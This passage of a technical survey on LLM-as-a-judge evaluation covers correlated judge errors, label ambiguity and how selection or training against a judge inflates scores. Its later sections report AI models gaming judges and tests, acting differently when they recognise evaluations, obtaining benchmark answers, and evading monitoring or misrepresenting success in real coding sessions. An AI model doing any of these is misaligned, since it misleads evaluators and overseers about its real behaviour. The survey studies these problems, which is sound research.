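### A sensitivity analysis on five datasets

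Since the answer depends on the data, Vossler and colleagues propose checking how far a ranking changes as the assumptions weaken. Their Bayesian method has two settings. The first, ω, controls how much a judge's treatment may differ between models, from 0 (no difference) to 8 (differences dominate the scores). The second, β_max, controls how well the judge is expected to tell grades apart. The procedure has three steps:

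1. Estimate the ranking with ω = 0 and β_max = 5.
2. Raise ω to 8 in stages and record how the ranking changes.
3. Return ω to 0 and vary β_max from 0 to 20.

If the order survives, the evaluator can report it. Otherwise the evaluator needs a reason to narrow the range of assumptions, or some labels.

Vossler and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, mostly using Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as judges, which they chose because they were imperfect. They compared the method with averaging the judges' scores and calculating confidence intervals by resampling, which accounts only for sampling error.

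| Benchmark | Correlation with true ranking: Bayesian | Averaging | 95% intervals containing the true rank: Bayesian | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU Pro (professional knowledge) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 92% | 73% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |

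The rankings improved little. The main benefit was wider intervals that contained the true ranks more often, although on Omni-MATH they still missed a quarter of them. The true scores for Omni-MATH also came from language-model judges, this time given reference solutions, so both sets of scores may share some errors.

Raising ω hardly changed the rankings on GPQA, SummEval and MT-Bench, where the correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU Pro, but the method's final ranking on MMLU Pro was still among its most accurate. A ranking that is sensitive to ω depends on the assumption of constant error rates, but it can still be accurate.

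The assumption that judges do better than chance also matters. A version of the method that did not enforce it produced a nearly reversed ranking on MMLU Pro, with a correlation of −0.89. It estimated that the judge passed 84% of wrong answers and 63% of correct ones, which explained the verdicts as well as the reverse rates would have.

### Estimating judges' errors from their disagreements

Several judges can provide more than an order. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed treating the true label as a hidden quantity and estimating it together with each rater's error rates, an approach that *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) applies to language-model judges. This is a *latent-class model*, and the usual way to fit it is simple:

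1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional label.
2. Calculate each judge's q1 and q0 against these labels.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known. Two judges then agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth, and the covariance of their verdicts is

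C₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)·J₁·J₂.

With a third judge, C₁₂·C₁₃/C₂₃ = θ(1 − θ)·J₁², which depends only on θ and the first judge's J. The frequency of three-way agreement then gives θ. Three yes-or-no judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and because the pattern frequencies must add up to one, only seven are independent. Seven is exactly enough to find θ and the judges' six error rates.

The method fails when judges share mistakes. Suppose half the answers are correct. Judges 1 and 2 are each right 80% of the time (J = 0.6) but always make the same mistakes, while judge 3 errs independently and is right 90% of the time (J = 0.8). The covariance is 0.25 between the first two judges and 0.12 between either of them and judge 3. The formula gives J = 1 for judges 1 and 2, and 0.48 for judge 3. It therefore ranks the most accurate judge last, and collecting more answers would only make the wrong estimates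 more precise.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* uses Ising models, which add terms for judges' tendency to agree with each other. But three judges provide too few independent statistics to also estimate these terms, so the evaluator needs more judges or more assumptions.

### How many mistakes current models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among the models that failed. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time.

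In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the earlier formula for repeated votes, the three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

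Less capable judges made errors that were more independent. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so adding judges with more independent errors does not necessarily make a panel more accurate.

Ignoring the dependence between judges' votes can create false findings. Hossain and colleagues ran simulated tests on one RewardBench category. In 28% of the tests, they found a significant difference when they counted every judge's vote as separate evidence but not when they counted each pair of answers once.

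In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method with nine models as judges. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than a majority vote at 72.0%. On another dataset, the method was slightly better than a majority vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%.

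Unanimous agreement among the judges was weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges still provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges.

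All these studies needed trusted labels to measure the correlations. Without such labels, an evaluator can see only how often the judges agree, and two judges who are usually right can agree as often as two who share a misconception.

### When raters legitimately disagree

Human labels can be doubtful even when every rater is careful. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether a comment is toxic. Evaluators usually make each rater pick one answer. The researchers break the resulting answers down as

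forced answers = F·E·(considered views),

where the matrix E describes slips of attention and F describes how raters choose when they find several answers reasonable.

Suppose 30% of raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 30% consider it clearly not toxic, and 40% think either answer is reasonable. If nine in ten of the last group choose "toxic", 66% of all raters do, and the majority label is "toxic". If only one in ten does, the total is 34% and the majority label is "not toxic", although nobody's opinion has changed. An evaluator who sees only the 66% can't distinguish this group from one in which 66% are certain the comment is toxic.

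A judge that resolves ambiguous cases differently from the raters will appear inaccurate even if it would rate the same answers as reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that best matched the raters' answers when raters had to pick just one performed 34% worse than the judge chosen after allowing for ambiguity.

They propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. The evaluator can then define the target explicitly, for example by counting a comment as toxic if at least half the raters accept that label. In the example, 70% accept it, no matter which answer the undecided raters would have chosen. The evaluator still has to choose a definition when using prediction-powered inference, because the method estimates whatever the labels measure.

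### Models that outperform their graders

On some questions with one right answer, the tested model is right more often than the available experts. For example, an expert might write an answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80 right. Two models answer those 80 correctly, and of the other 20, the first model gets 10 right and the second gets 15. The key is wrong on those 20, so it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers right. The first model is right on 90 questions and scores 90, while the second is right on 95 but scores 85.

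*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the ranking reverses completely on yes-or-no questions whenever the tested models get everything right that the grader does. Although the key is 80% accurate, it ranks these models worse than chance would, because it accepts every wrong answer they give. Real models don't always get right everything that the grader does. In the paper's test with Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

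An evaluator in this position needs at least some labels from better experts. Dorner and colleagues study how much a judge can reduce the number needed. With unlimited judged answers, the earlier formula for effective labels makes each expert label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels. They prove that no unbiased method does better. Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the tested model's answers are. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many expert labels as without the judge.

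For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes ten mistakes, the judge is most useful when it rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. Half its rejections are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and each label is as informative as 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge's ten mistakes are instead to accept the ten wrong answers, it passes everything and adds no information.

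Most judges fall well short of the limit. The judge from the earlier examples, with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80, gives 89% correct verdicts on a model that is right 90% of the time, and makes each label worth 1.45 labels used without the judge. The limit also applies to safety tests. If a model behaves well in 95% of its answers, only a judge with more than 95% correct verdicts could more than double the value of the labels.

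The theorem applies to yes-or-no scores with labels on a random sample of answers. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could make each label as useful as up to four labels without a judge. Such a judge is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Sampling answers to label separately within groups of similar questions might also help, but it rarely beat the limit in their tests. On MMLU and MT-Bench, yes-or-no judges more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

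### What an evaluator can still report

Without labels, correcting a suspected bias is risky. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, adjusting for length made it harder to find the best summaries in SummEval, because people also gave longer summaries higher scores. On another dataset, the method found a smaller share of the two best answers after the adjustment (0.52, down from 0.58). An evaluator who can't tell whether length reflects quality should report the ranking with and without the adjustment.

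Bounds are often more useful than a single corrected score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained estimate. Evaluators can also calculate simple bounds by hand. For the readings of 0.70 and 0.60, ignoring sampling error, they are:

| Assumption about the judge | A's true rate | B's true rate | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
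| Same error rates on both models, better than chance | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 0.86 | 0.10 to 1 |
| Same error rates on both, with q1 from 0.85 to 0.95 and q0 from 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| The same limits, but error rates may differ between models | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.67 | −0.02 to 0.30 |

The first row supports a ranking and a minimum lead but barely narrows down either model's true rate. The second supports a fairly precise estimate of the lead, if the limits on q1 and q0 come from labelled tests on similar material. In the third row, B could be slightly better, so an evaluator who can't justify assuming equal error rates should publish the range without naming a winner.

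## Models that respond to the test or are selected by it

Limits on a judge's error rates hold only for answers like those used to measure the rates. When a developer uses the judge to choose answers or train a model, the answers shift towards those the judge scores higher. A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case even perfect labels describe only its behaviour under test.

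### Keeping only the answers that pass

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, half of them good, and a judge with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80 grades them. It passes 450 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the developer keeps these 550. The true share of good answers has risen from 0.50 to 450/550 = 0.82, so the selection was useful. But if the developer scores the kept answers with the same verdicts, every one passes, and the standard correction gives

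(1 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 1.14.

The selection has changed the judge's error rates. The judge accepted every answer in the kept set, good or bad, so on this set its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and J is zero. Reporting the impossible 1.14 as 1 would make a set with 18% bad answers look perfect. Running the same judge again would hardly help, because most judges repeat their mistakes.

A second judge can recover the true figure if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. If it also has the same error rates, it would pass 77% of the kept answers, and the formula converts that back to 0.82. But if it accepts half of the bad answers that the first judge accepted, it passes 83%, and the formula gives 0.90.

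### Choosing the best of many

Developers often sample n answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n selection*. A judge that looks adequate on average can be poor at picking the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality. Choosing by its scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between questions, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same question. The judge's scores were also so coarse that about 67% of its comparisons were ties.

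More selection can also make the results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a small artificial model in which the score overrates two rare, bad outputs. The average true reward is 0.31 without selection. It rises to about 0.68 as the sample size n grows, then falls towards 0.10 because the largest samples almost always contain an overrated output.

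A calibration set can easily miss such outputs. If one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge rates highly, a calibration set of 200 answers has an 18% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 4,096 has a 98% chance.

### Training on the score

Training can make rare flaws common. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy, measured against an answer key not used in training, stayed at about 0.20.

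Before training, the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a J of 0.313, and the correction would have worked:

(0.716 − 0.651)/0.313 = 0.21.

Applying the same error rates after training gives

(0.938 − 0.651)/0.313 = 0.92.

Unlike 1.14, this value is possible, so the evaluator has no sign that it is wrong. The false-positive rate had in fact risen to about 0.91, and J had fallen to 0.06.

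Zhou also ran a control that rewarded agreement with the answer key instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation. The size of the gap generalizes less well, because it can't exceed the share of wrong answers and Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy before training was 0.84 and the gap after training was 0.09.

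Training on an imperfect score can also reduce accuracy. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained on a substitute for correctness went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. The wrong answers that Zhou's judge accepted became shorter, so a correction for length bias would have caught at most one of these problems.

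In the most extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same uninformative text, rather than a model's output, as the answer to every question in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. The text achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

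The researchers designed the text to mislead the judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that current judges would fail in the same way. But it exposes a weakness in ordinary calibration. Fixed texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, so a test with those texts would have made the judge seem nearly immune to useless answers.

A probe's error rates can change in the same way if developers train a model to lower the probe's score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that training against probes or written reasoning may only make a behaviour harder to detect. They studied reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model is given. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between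 a late stage of capabilities training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or just stopped writing it down.

### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 10% of the others, and it recognises 80% of an evaluator's tests. The rate under test is

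0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%.

If the model never misclassifies real use as a test, its rate after release is 10%. The rate measured in the test would still be 2.8%, even with a million answers, all labeled correctly.

Researchers can ask a model directly whether a conversation is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use to 12 models. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best drew out its ability to tell the two apart. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

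This measurement has its own instrument error. In a separate experiment, six models each judged real-use transcripts from all six. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the ratings, although it should have made no difference. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts most like real use. Replacing the last few messages with the judge's own did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real conversations from the judge's own model family.

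Counting how often a model mentions being tested is easier but can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That drop alone doesn't show that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

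A model's activations can reveal that it is aware of being evaluated even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and real use. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine descriptions of Claude Mythos 5.2's activations during audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge concluded this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

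That percentage can't be used to correct a safety score, because it doesn't show the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes some cases where the activations indicated that the model recognised a test, and it behaved well. In others, they indicated that it recognised a test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

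### Which way the score moves

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence of its effect. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. A safety test would then make the model look safer than it is. But *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect differed between models.

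OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming an objective for the test moved the results substantially, in one direction if the objective was correct and in the other if it was wrong. A model's beliefs about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

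This may explain an apparently conflicting result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Because the sentence announced a test and hinted at what it measured, the experiment can't separate the two effects. The author calls the findings tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

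A model that recognizes a test can also get an inflated capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model identified the benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. A grader with a perfect answer key would mark those answers correct, but marks earned this way would not measure the model's ability to find information on the web.

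### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

**Fresh labels** are the most reliable remedy for selection. In the opening example, labelling a random 200 of the 550 answers that passed would estimate the share that are good with a standard error of at most 0.027. PPI++ can't use the original verdicts to improve this estimate, because they are all passes. Developers can also use labels to decide when to stop selecting. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a labelled set to detect when best-of-n selection begins to exploit the score.

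The labels go out of date if selection or training continues. If a developer compares many versions of a model on the same labelled set and releases the one that scores highest, part of its lead will be luck, so the final estimate needs a different labelled set. Labelling new test answers also doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

**Withheld instruments** are judges or probes that nobody uses for selection or training. They help only if they don't make the same mistakes as the instrument that was used. Zhou had other judges grade the trained model's answers. The last column applies the standard correction, using each judge's error rates from before training. The model's true accuracy was about 0.20 both before and after training.

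| Judge | False-positive rate before training | After training | Corrected accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.42 |

Every estimate is closer to the truth than the training judge's 0.92, but even the best is almost double the true accuracy. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's answer worked much better, reducing the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare the answers, which excludes most essays and research plans.

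**More realistic tests** address the problem of models recognizing a test, not the problem of models being selected by it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) compares real coding sessions with three kinds of audit: entirely simulated scenarios, invented scenarios in a working coding environment, and scenarios derived from real sessions. Both probes and the model's own ratings were best at distinguishing the entirely simulated audits from real sessions. The probes could not distinguish the audits derived from real sessions, and the ratings could not distinguish the invented scenarios in a working environment.

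Anthropic attributes the disagreement to the choice of real sessions. The sessions used for one comparison contained another model's replies, which raised the probe scores but lowered the ratings. This resembles the error that Li and colleagues found, so neither measure is enough to establish that a test is realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Some dangerous situations have no real transcripts from which to build a test.

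An evaluator with access to the activations can try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested instead. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add optional type annotations to its code more often in evaluations than in real use. Altering its activations made it write code under evaluation as it would in deployment. They could check this because they had trained the difference into the model. On an ordinary model, a change in behaviour could also be a side effect of the steering, as when honesty steering made AuditBench models admit to faults they didn't have.

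Deployment data measure the behaviour people want to know about. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. False positives can easily distort rates this low, and the data arrive only after some people have started using the model. They also provide little evidence about situations that users have not yet met.

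Comparing test results with deployment data measures the gap between them for one model. An evaluator who subtracts that gap from the next model's test score is assuming that both models react to tests the same way. But in peralice's experiment, the same added sentence changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate by 4 points and its successor's by 27.
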